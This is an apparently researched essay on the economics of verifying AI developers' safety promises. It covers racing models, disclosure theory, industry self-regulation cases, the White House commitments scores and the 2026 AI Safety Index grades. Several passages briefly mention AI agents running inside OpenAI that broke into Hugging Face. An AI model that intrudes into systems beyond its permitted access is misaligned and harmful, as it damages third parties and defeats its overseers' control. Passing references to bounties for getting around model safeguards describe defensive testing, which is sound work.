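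Bova and colleagues recommend paying every overseer 1.2 unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe work. A competent overseer then gains 0.2, while an incompetent one loses its payment when companies take advantage of it. This works only if the government has some ability to monitor companies itself, so that it can find breaches the overseer missed.

The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), describes the overseers as auditors. It finds that paying them in this way helped less in a market of about 10 AI companies than in one of 50. That is a reason for caution about frontier AI, which has few developers.

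### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Later that month, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models when two profit-maximising developers would slow down without government intervention. Each developer continually chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race at full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

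There is no danger while both developers stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Until then, a developer with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α measures how much a developer gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. The model assumes that α is greater than β, so both developers profit if they advance together.

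Suppose racing increases a developer's profits at a rate of 60% a year and reduces its rival's at 40%, so profits grow at 20% a year if both race. If safety advances at half of full speed, profits grow at 10% a year when both keep pace with it. Both developers discount future profits at 30% a year. For each unit of initial annual profit, keeping pace forever is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ), where λ is the annual rate of disaster above the threshold, which we assume is constant.

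| Rate of disaster, λ | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing, but not keeping pace forever |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 | Either |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | Keeping pace, but not always racing |

In these equilibria, developers respond only to their current capabilities and the state of safety research. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), or 10% in this example. That is the extra profit growth both developers get by racing together instead of keeping pace, so below it racing is worth the danger to them.

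The upper boundary is (1 − g)α, or 30%. A developer slightly ahead of a rival that always races can remove the danger for a while by staying on the safety threshold until the rival catches up. Waiting means giving up profit growth of 30% a year, which is worthwhile if the rate of disaster is higher than that. When the danger instead grows with distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

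Between the two boundaries, both developers would prefer to keep pace, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader earns 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing immediately, but only 0.3396 if it waits for its rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing.

Even when keeping pace is an equilibrium, developers don't necessarily do it from every starting point. A leader slightly above the threshold may pause while safety research and its rival catch up, but a leader far above it keeps racing because the wait would be too long.

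Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall to 5% and 15%, so constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a 20% rate of disaster.

### Finding out too late

Between the boundaries, developers can also support cooperation with a threat. Each keeps pace as long as the other does, and races forever if it discovers that the other has cheated. The threat works only if they discover cheating soon enough, so Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when a developer's new capabilities stay hidden for L years, until it deploys them.

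With the figures above and a 20% rate of disaster, cheating is worth 10 − 6.67e^(−0.1L), where L is the delay in years and value is measured from when the first secretly developed model goes on sale. That is about 4.0 for a one-year delay, 4.5 for two years and 5.1 for three. Keeping pace is worth 5, so cooperation can last if the delay is no more than about 2.9 years. At a 12% rate of disaster, the limit falls to about six months, because there is less to lose from a race.

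Detecting cheating earlier makes a difference only when the danger lies between the two boundaries, where developers would benefit from mutual restraint but would be tempted to cheat. Above the upper boundary, cooperation can survive any delay in detection because the danger itself discourages cheating, while below the lower boundary it can't survive even the shortest delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could help by tracking progress inside a developer. If the rate of disaster is 12% and models stay secret for a year, cheating is worth about 5.4, so cooperation fails. If an evaluator revealed internal progress within three months, cheating would be worth about 4.8 and cooperation could survive.

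For this to work, rivals have to learn what the evaluator finds, but developers may not want them to know how far their research has progressed. The evaluator might instead report only whether each developer had stayed within an agreed limit. This version of the model also assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that a system can be dangerous before then, so a check that lets rivals respond sooner may still come too late to prevent harm.

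*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July 2026, deals more directly with how quickly developers learn that a rival has stopped. In its model, two developers each decide when to stop permanently, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, both may race until a disaster happens, because a developer that stops falls behind long before its rival responds. If the average delay is short enough and some further conditions hold, both always stop eventually. They can still overshoot the limit that would apply if they learned of each other's stops instantly, but the average amount by which they can do so shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

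Faster news can also make cooperation harder when developers don't trust each other. If each thinks its rival might never stop, whatever happens, both are tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what they lose by waiting.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh assume there is only about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop. One unit of time is the average length of a race before disaster. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive, both developers can agree to stop at the same time. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement fails and they race until disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6, a developer can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm by making the agreement fail, and a larger improvement would undo that harm.

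### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a real-world test of promises without penalties. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on issues such as pollution and accidents. In its early years, the programme didn't require outside audits or impose explicit sanctions on members that broke the codes.

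In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care, using the emissions that more than 3,000 chemical plants had to report to the US government in the decade to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did.

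Companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't, so this comparison alone can't show the programme's effect. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that membership substantially reduced industrial accidents.

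The difference may arise because an accident can injure a plant's own staff and stop production, while routine pollution mostly harms the plant's neighbours. Companies may have kept the promises that were in their own interest. If so, the accident results show that a programme without sanctions can still help companies do what already benefits them, perhaps by spreading good practice.

The pollution results also suggest that publishing information isn't always enough. Anyone could look up a plant's reported emissions, but those figures didn't show whether the plant had followed the codes, and the programme didn't penalise poor results. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

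Responsible Care is only a partial parallel to AI safety commitments. It had many more members than there are frontier developers, and one member's pollution didn't threaten to end the industry's profits. But after Bhopal, chemical companies knew that one firm's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation, and this shared interest wasn't enough to make members cut pollution faster than other companies.

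### Access without evidence

Letting evaluators into a company doesn't guarantee that they will learn whether it keeps its promises. Major AI companies have now agreed to give outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that this produces useful results.

An evaluator's ability to detect breaches matters most when the evaluator reports no problems. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is keeping its promise, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator would detect a breach 90% of the time, a clean report raises the outsider's confidence to about 91%. If it would detect a breach 30% of the time, confidence rises to only 59%. If it could never detect one, confidence stays at 50%.

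Restrictions on publication have a similar effect. If an evaluator detects 60% of breaches but the developer can suppress half of its findings, outsiders learn of only 30%. In the example with a 60% risk of a setback, a 60% detection rate would deter unsafe work, but 30% would not. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have good reason to ignore the evaluator's presence.

The evidence an audit can provide also depends on what it examines. Bova et al. distinguish three kinds of audit. Governance audits check whether a company follows its procedures, technical audits investigate how its AI systems can fail, and empirical audits measure the effects of systems already in use. They argue that only technical and empirical audits provide direct evidence about the systems. A governance audit can still check whether a company has kept a promise to follow a procedure.

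Developers and evaluators can address much of the objection by agreeing on terms in advance. The conditions that outside evaluators published in September 2026 already cover access, independence and freedom to publish. An agreement could also list the promises to be checked, the records needed to check each one and the evaluator's deadline for reporting. It could let the evaluator publish any request the developer refused, so outsiders would know which promises the evaluator could not check.

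Such terms are themselves promises, but an evaluator who can speak publicly is well placed to notice when the developer breaks them. The evaluator's competence is harder to specify. An evaluator may have every file it asked for and still miss a dangerous capability, and a contract can't set the detection rate in advance. Planting known problems in a test system and counting how many the evaluator finds would give an estimate, though evaluators may be better at finding planted problems than ones a developer has tried to hide.

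## Do customers reward verified safety?

An outside evaluator may produce good evidence that a developer keeps its promises, but the developer bears the burden of letting the evaluator in. Customers could make up for this by preferring suppliers that outsiders have checked, or by paying them more. The adoption game with a fixed pool of business assumed that such customers exist. A well-known economic argument from 1981 implies that they should push almost every developer into accepting checks.

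### When silence gives a firm away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that a seller can't profit from hiding its quality if disclosure is free, outsiders can verify the disclosure, and buyers are sceptical. Economists call this "unravelling".

Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of AI developer. Buyers who knew how safe each product was would pay 100 for the safest, 40 for the middle one and 10 for the least safe. If every developer stays silent, buyers can't tell them apart and pay the average, 50. The safest developers can gain 50 by letting outsiders check them. Once they do, buyers realise that a silent developer's product is worth either 40 or 10, so they pay 25 for it. The middle developers then gain 15 by letting outsiders check them too. Only the least safe developers stay silent, and buyers pay them 10.

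The cost of disclosure can stop this process early. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when firms must pay to disclose, those above a certain quality do so and the rest stay silent. Suppose a check costs 35. The best developers still disclose because they keep 65, more than they could earn by staying silent. A middle developer would keep only 5, less than the 10 it could earn by staying silent even if buyers assumed it was among the worst.

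If the check costs 20, the outcome depends on what buyers expect. A middle developer that discloses keeps 20 after paying for the check. If buyers expect it to disclose, they pay only 10 for a silent developer's product, so it does better by disclosing. If they don't expect it to disclose, they pay 25 for a silent developer's product, so it stays silent. Once buyers are used to asking for evidence, the habit can therefore sustain itself.

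Inattentive buyers can stop unravelling even if disclosure is free. Suppose 80% of buyers draw no conclusion from silence and keep paying 50 for an unchecked product. A middle developer earns 40 from each buyer if it discloses. If it stays silent, it earns an average of at least 42, because most buyers pay 50 and the others pay at least 10.

Sellers may also not know the quality of their own products. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers who know their quality is low can then withhold what they know and pass as uninformed. This obstacle seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where a developer may not know how dangerous its new model is.

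In their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin report that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice. Ginger Zhe Jin describes a typical case, salad dressing, in *Competition and disclosure incentives* (2005). Before a 1990 US law required nutrition labels, all the makers that disclosed sold relatively healthy dressings, but many makers disclosed nothing.

### Why a rival may prefer to stay unchecked

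Avner Shaked and John Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) explains why a firm's decision might depend on what its competitors do, which it doesn't in the simplest version of unravelling. If two firms sell products of the same quality, they undercut each other until neither makes much profit. Both may earn more if one sells a better product at a higher price and the other sells a cheaper, lower-quality one.

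Suppose two developers, A and B, sell models that are identical except that outsiders may have checked one of them. There are 3 million customers, and each buys one subscription. The most that a customer would pay extra for a checked model varies evenly from $0 to $60. If only A adopts, the equilibrium prices are $40 for A and $20 for B. The 2 million customers who value the check at more than $20 choose A, and the other million choose B. A therefore takes in $80 million and B takes in $20 million. If both adopt or neither does, competition drives the price down to zero, since serving another customer costs nothing in this example. Verification costs $10 million, so the profits in millions of dollars are as follows:

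| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | −10, −10 | 70, 20 |
| **A does not adopt** | 20, 70 | 0, 0 |

A gains 70 by adopting if B doesn't, but loses 30 by adopting if B does. The choices are strategic substitutes because customers differ in how much they care about safety. B benefits when A adopts, because B can then earn money from the customers who care least about safety. A real developer in B's position might offer them a cheaper, faster or less restricted model.

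The example exaggerates the effect because its models are otherwise identical. Real models differ in price, speed and skill at particular tasks, so a developer that copied its rival's audit would still have something distinctive to sell. The more the products differ in other ways, the less a developer needs to differ in verification.

### Health insurers and voluntary accreditation

Jin tested this idea on American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that mainly cover care from doctors under contract with them. Patients find it hard to judge the quality of that care, even after receiving it. In 1991, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit, began offering to accredit HMOs. Applicants paid a $10,000 fee and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 preparing for the review. The committee published the results, including refusals.

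By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied, though they covered 69% of HMO patients. From 1996, HMOs could also publish standardised statistics through the committee, such as how many patients they screened for breast cancer. The committee didn't charge for this, but only about 30% of HMOs took part each year.

Jin compared 3,020 counties between 1991 and 1998, a period when the average number of HMOs per county rose from 3.2 to 5.5. She controlled for differences in costs and demand, such as income, health risks and the size of local employers. In counties with more HMOs:

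- the first application for accreditation came earlier;
- at least one HMO was more likely to apply;
- all of them were less likely to apply;
- a smaller share applied on average.

The first three results would be likely even if HMOs ignored each other. If each HMO had a 36% chance of applying, at least one would apply in 59% of counties with two HMOs and 93% of counties with six. All would apply in 13% of counties with two and 0.2% of counties with six. The fall in the average share of HMOs applying is more informative, because adding HMOs that decide independently wouldn't change that share. It would fall if a market had room for only a limited number of accredited HMOs.

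Jin also found that an HMO's decision to disclose was more likely to discourage its rivals from disclosing where there were more competitors. In the raw data, competing HMOs' disclosure decisions were positively correlated, but local conditions that affect all HMOs alike could produce such a correlation.

The results also count against two other explanations. One is that the first firm to disclose has to teach customers what the information means, and its competitors then benefit without doing that work. If so, HMOs in crowded markets would have waited for each other, but they were the earliest to apply. The other is that firms use disclosure to show small differences in quality. More competition should then have raised the share of firms that disclosed, but it did not.

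Jin warns that her county results show a correlation, not an effect of competition, because something she couldn't observe might influence both how many HMOs enter a county and how many disclose. Each HMO also made a single disclosure decision for all its counties, so the counties don't provide 3,020 independent tests.

Some evidence suggests that customers cared. Large employers such as Xerox required or requested accreditation. Studies that Jin cites found that people responded to accreditation and overall ratings, but not to detailed measures of quality. Her own earlier research found that one HMO's favourable rating also helped its competitors gain Medicare patients, so disclosure didn't only take business from competitors.

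This is good evidence that demand can make voluntary checks strategic substitutes. It is less clear that the same would happen among AI developers, because patients had a personal interest in the quality that the accreditors examined, while many of the worst risks of AI fall on people who aren't the developer's customers.

### What buyers do with an incomplete label

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) tested how people choose between AI systems when some are much worse than they appear. Economists call such products lemons. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer.

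A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw no information about quality. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the lemons also had a good label because they did well in tests and failed in use. A final group of 30, facing nine lemons, also saw a second label that let them identify the good system with certainty.

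The label became less useful as lemons became more common:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a good label is right | Extra coins per ten decisions for participants who saw accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Accuracy labels helped participants avoid lemons in every group. With three lemons, the labels added the equivalent of about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions, but they had no statistically significant effect on how often people delegated. If buyers of AI behave the same way, partial disclosure may move business from worse suppliers to better ones without attracting many new customers, leaving developers to compete for a largely fixed pool of business.

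Participants earned 91 more coins per ten decisions with full information than with none. But they still delegated only 58% of their decisions when they could see which system was right 90% of the time. They lost an average of 147 coins over the experiment by not using that system for every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this.

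The experiment doesn't show how much customers would pay for verification, because the price was fixed and no seller chose whether to disclose. Its labels described accuracy and data quality, and participants saw the effects of both in their earnings within seconds. Buyers may give much less weight to a label about a danger they never expect to see.

### How a model provider earns money from safety

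A company can profit from safety even if it doesn't pay for accidents itself. In Tsoy's analysis of a single AI provider, the businesses that buy access bear the cost when its model misbehaves. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

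A safer model saves the businesses money on accidents and extra training, so they are willing to pay a higher fee. Suppose an improvement would save ten businesses $1 million each, and the provider can negotiate fee increases worth half of the savings, or $5 million in total. The provider will make the improvement if it costs $4 million but not if it costs $7 million, even though the businesses would save $10 million.

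The businesses could solve this problem by jointly paying the provider $8 million, but in Tsoy's model each negotiates alone. Charging per use instead of by subscription makes the problem worse. A usage fee raises a business's costs on every sale, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors, so it agrees to pay less overall.

The businesses may spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Each wants fewer accidents than its competitors so that it can charge less and take their customers. But Tsoy finds that stronger competition can also reduce safety spending, because it leaves each business with less profit to protect.

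Adding more providers might not change how much they invest in safety. In an informal extension of the model, Tsoy argues that a business that could switch to another supplier can negotiate a lower fee, but that extra safety still raises the fee by the same amount. The argument depends on switching being costly, because otherwise competition would eliminate providers' profits. He also finds that moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider leaves safety unchanged, since the provider charges more for access.

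In all these cases, the businesses know how much safety training the provider has done. If they didn't, they would have no reason to pay more for it. Verification could therefore help a provider profit from safety. But businesses can learn about many everyday failures just by using the model, so an outside evaluator is more useful for dangers that don't appear in ordinary use.

Those include the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out. In his model, accidents rise in proportion to use, and more safety training steadily reduces the avoidable ones. For example, four times as much safety data might halve their cost. This reasonably describes bad advice or offensive language, which occur often enough for a business to count and budget for them. But a catastrophe might happen only once, cost more than the business is worth, and mainly harm people who never dealt with the business. More training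 data also might not predictably reduce the risk.

### Stopping at the buyer's minimum

Customers who demand checks may not demand thorough ones. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a vendor that sells an AI system to another organisation. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to do to prevent harm. The customer buys only if the system meets a minimum level of auditability, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The vendor faces a penalty if there is evidence of harm.

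The vendor makes its system exactly as auditable as the customer requires, because going further would cost money and make a penalty more likely without winning more business. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance if the vendor also does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to prevent it, and the customer requires a minimum auditability of only 0.2. If switching to another vendor is very costly, the customer can do little with evidence of a problem, so it hardly monitors the system, and the chance of harm is 37%. The chance falls to 27% if switching is easier, and to zero if strong independent audits are added. With the same high switching cost, raising the minimum auditability from 0.2 to 0.5 would reduce the chance of harm from 37% to about 19%.

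These numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one vendor. It also partly assumes its main result, because the customer gives the vendor no reward for exceeding the minimum. If some customers paid more for deeper audits, a vendor might offer them. But many organisations do choose suppliers using a list of requirements that each supplier either meets or doesn't.

If AI developers' customers behave like this, the developers' audits should be similar in depth and stay close to the minimum that large buyers require. Developers would do more when buyers raised the minimum, whether or not their rivals had already done more.

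### What business customers and insurers pay for

Anthropic has often claimed that safety is good for business. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She may be right, but she was describing her own company's customers, and Anthropic benefits if people believe her. The company's sales can't show whether safety attracts customers, who may choose its models for their coding ability, price or other qualities.

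To measure how much more customers would pay for verified safety, researchers would need a comparison in which only verification changes. They might offer business customers the same model with and without an independent audit, or compare a developer's sales before and after an audit that coincided with no other news. No published study appears to have done this for a frontier developer.

Large companies commonly require software suppliers to provide an independent auditor's report on data security before signing a contract, so customers can make verification a condition of sale. But these customers are protecting their own data, and a supplier can pass such an audit without anyone testing whether its AI model could help someone make a weapon.

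How customers respond may also depend on the seller. Dranove and Jin suggest that good independent reviews especially help companies without a strong brand, and cite the common view that such reviews helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. A little-known AI developer might therefore gain more from an audit than a famous one. This would partly offset large developers' advantage of spreading a fixed verification cost over more sales.

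Insurers have a more direct reason to value safety, since they pay when something goes wrong. In 1894, American fire insurers set up the testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which charged manufacturers to test electrical devices and reported on their safety. Dranove and Jin also note that many health insurers won't pay for treatment at hospitals without professional accreditation. Similarly, if a $1 million audit reduced an AI developer's expected claims from $5 million to $3 million a year, its insurer could cut the premium by enough to cover the audit.

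Evidence from the AI insurance market is mixed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines audits of AI agents with insurance for them. Its business depends on some customers valuing both, but it deals with deployed agents rather than the catastrophic risks of frontier models. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers that exclude these claims would have no reason to reward developers for reducing the risks behind them.

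Even an insurer that covers a catastrophe pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year, and the policy's limit is $300 million. Halving that chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $150,000. The insurer would have reason to pay for a cheap questionnaire, but not for a team of embedded evaluators.

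### Harms that buyers have no reason to price

A customer has good reason to pay for protection against harm to itself, such as bad advice, leaked data or an AI agent that deletes its files, but much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the model still works just as well for a bank. The bank might care for moral reasons or worry about its reputation, but it doesn't lose money on each sale as Tsoy's travel agency does.

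Harm can also happen before a product is on sale. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so a customer choosing between finished models could easily have seen the incident as irrelevant to its purchase.

A global catastrophe would hurt customers too, but one customer can do little to prevent it by changing supplier. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, and there is a 1% chance that it causes a disaster costing each of them $1 billion. Each faces an expected loss of $10 million. If each departure reduced the risk equally, and the risk reached zero once every customer had left, a customer would reduce its own expected loss by only $1,000 by leaving. Its departure would reduce the other customers' combined expected loss by almost $10 million, but they would have no reason to pay for this unless they could agree to act together.

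Governments are the main exception, because they buy AI and have to deal with disasters that affect the public. A government could reasonably pay more for a model that outsiders had tested for dangerous capabilities, even if its own staff would never use those capabilities.

Checks that protect customers sometimes also protect other people. A monitoring system that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files might also stop it from breaking into another company, so businesses could end up paying for some protection against larger risks. They are much less likely to pay for tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because the result doesn't affect how well the model writes software or answers customers' questions.

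## Which developers have adopted verifiable practices?

Two groups of researchers have reviewed developers' publications and promises in enough detail to partly establish which outside checks each company accepts in practice.

### How 16 companies carried out their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024.

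The commitments were vague, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. The commitment on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws, became three indicators: whether the company's own staff did it, whether outside experts did it, and whether it covered every risk the White House had listed. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

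The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The averages for each commitment also varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
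| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, but Wang and colleagues gave them credit anyway. Protecting model weights has two possible scores because the paper is inconsistent about whether Palantir, a data analysis company, earned nothing or full marks, but it ranks last with either score.

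These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own published material, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require them to publish anything. A company that guards its weights closely but discloses nothing about it gets the same zero as one that barely guards them. Companies can have good reason not to disclose this, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief.

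A company can also earn a point by describing a practice that nobody outside the company can check. Some companies also judged their own records generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information about risks because it had released material to the public, although the promise was to share it with governments and other companies. Salesforce pointed to a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

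Only a few of the 30 indicators involve a check by an outsider. Eight of the 16 companies had outside experts red-team their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. These agreements are the closest thing in the study to a verifiable practice, because they gave an outsider some evidence that wasn't fully under the companies' control.

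### Did signing early make a difference?

The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the probability of the six members taking the top six places would be 1 in 8,008. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

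These two results cover nearly the same companies, because six of the seven July signatories are the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, met only 37% of the indicators, level with the weakest of the September group. This is weak evidence that signing early did little by itself, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

Signing early may have influenced companies by giving them a public promise to keep, or the first companies to sign may already have been doing most of what the White House asked. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring. Telling the two apart would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, and the study has no scores from before July 2023. The same problem affects Forum membership. The Forum publishes guidance that may help its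 members keep their promises, but its four founders set it up in the same month that they signed.

The pattern nearly disappears for outside red-teaming. Four of the six Forum members did it, as did four of the other ten companies. If those eight companies had been picked at random from the 16, at least four would have been Forum members about 30% of the time. A company's total score is also a poor guide to whether it lets outsiders test its models. Microsoft met 73% of all the indicators without showing that outsiders had red-teamed its models, while Stability AI, which makes image generators, met 37% and did show it.

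The gap is even clearer at IBM, which scored 86% on public reporting and zero on red-teaming. IBM also scored 95 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that rates developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, from the data behind a model to how people use it. xAI scored 14. Such disclosure is useful, but a developer can explain in detail how it built a model without letting anybody check whether it kept a safety promise.

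### What the 2026 grades measure

The White House study left out several important developers, including xAI and all the Chinese ones, and its evidence is old. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff compiled the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades.

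Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D−. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI all failed.

The overall grades are a poor measure of verification because they also cover military contracts, user privacy, treatment of whistleblowers and much else. Alibaba Cloud finished ahead of xAI, although there was no record of outsiders testing either company's flagship model before release. Alibaba Cloud ranked higher partly because the reviewers gave it a C− and xAI an F for the harm their products already do. Anthropic came top overall even though OpenAI did better on assessing risks and one reviewer thought Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint".

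The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics, whatever its safety practices. The grades also depend on the reviewers' opinions, and a different panel could easily have graded Meta or Z.ai higher or lower. The factual entries about who tested which model are much less affected by these problems.

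### Who lets outsiders test and audit

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had outsiders test their flagship models before release. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named one outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI named five organisations, including the British institute and its American counterpart, and it gave outside testers versions of the model with some or all of the refusals removed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that the longest continuous access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks. That is at the short end of the range for the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

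None of the four gave testers full freedom to publish what they found before release. Testers of OpenAI's models can publish freely about the released product but need approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over its own system card. Google DeepMind writes the public summary itself. Anthropic lets testers publish after it has reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it. Meta's terms aren't public. Outside readers therefore still rely partly on the developer's choice of what to include.

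Another indicator measures whether independent experts reviewed the company's own safety tests to check that it reported the results accurately and interpreted them sensibly. The institute found no evidence of such reviews at any of the nine companies. This is the more important gap for verification, because outside tests of a model don't show whether the developer kept its promises about its own testing.

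Audits of whole safety frameworks were almost as rare. Anthropic promises in its framework that an outside party will review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether the outcome was safe. It also promises outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important, but Anthropic's own executives, board or trustees decide whether an omission meets that standard. OpenAI's framework calls for independent audits of its security controls, which would cover the protection of model weights but not most of its other promises. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no outside audit, and the other four companies have no published framework.

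Several companies also pay outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that works on any harmful question, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in a two-month programme in 2026. Both required participants to sign confidentiality agreements, so the programmes help the companies fix flaws but give the public little evidence. xAI's programme covers ordinary security bugs but not the behaviour of its models.

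The next table combines the institute's findings on testing and audits with each company's circumstances. The entries on resources and customers are rough descriptions, because the companies don't report either in a comparable way.

| Developer | Outside tests before release | Outside audit in its framework | Resources | Main customers | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yearly review of procedures | Very large, from investors and sales | Businesses, especially programmers | US |
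| OpenAI | Yes | Security controls only | Very large, from investors and sales | Consumers and businesses | US |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | None described | Very large, from its parent Alphabet | Users of Google products; businesses | UK, with a US parent |
| Meta | Yes | None described | Very large, from advertising | Users of its social networks | US |
| xAI | None specified | None described | Very large, mainly from investors | Subscribers and users of X | US |
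| Alibaba Cloud | No public record | No framework | Very large, from its parent Alibaba | Cloud computing customers | China |
| Z.ai | None commissioned | No framework | Smaller, from investors | Businesses and programmers | China |
| DeepSeek | No public record | No framework | Smaller, backed by a hedge fund | Consumers and programmers | China |
| Mistral | No public record | No framework | Smaller, from investors | European businesses and governments | France |

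The entries for companies without outside tests aren't equally certain. Z.ai told the institute in its survey response that it had commissioned none. The other four didn't answer the survey, so they may have used outside testers without announcing it. The table also covers only one moment, just before the summer when OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to accept embedded evaluators.

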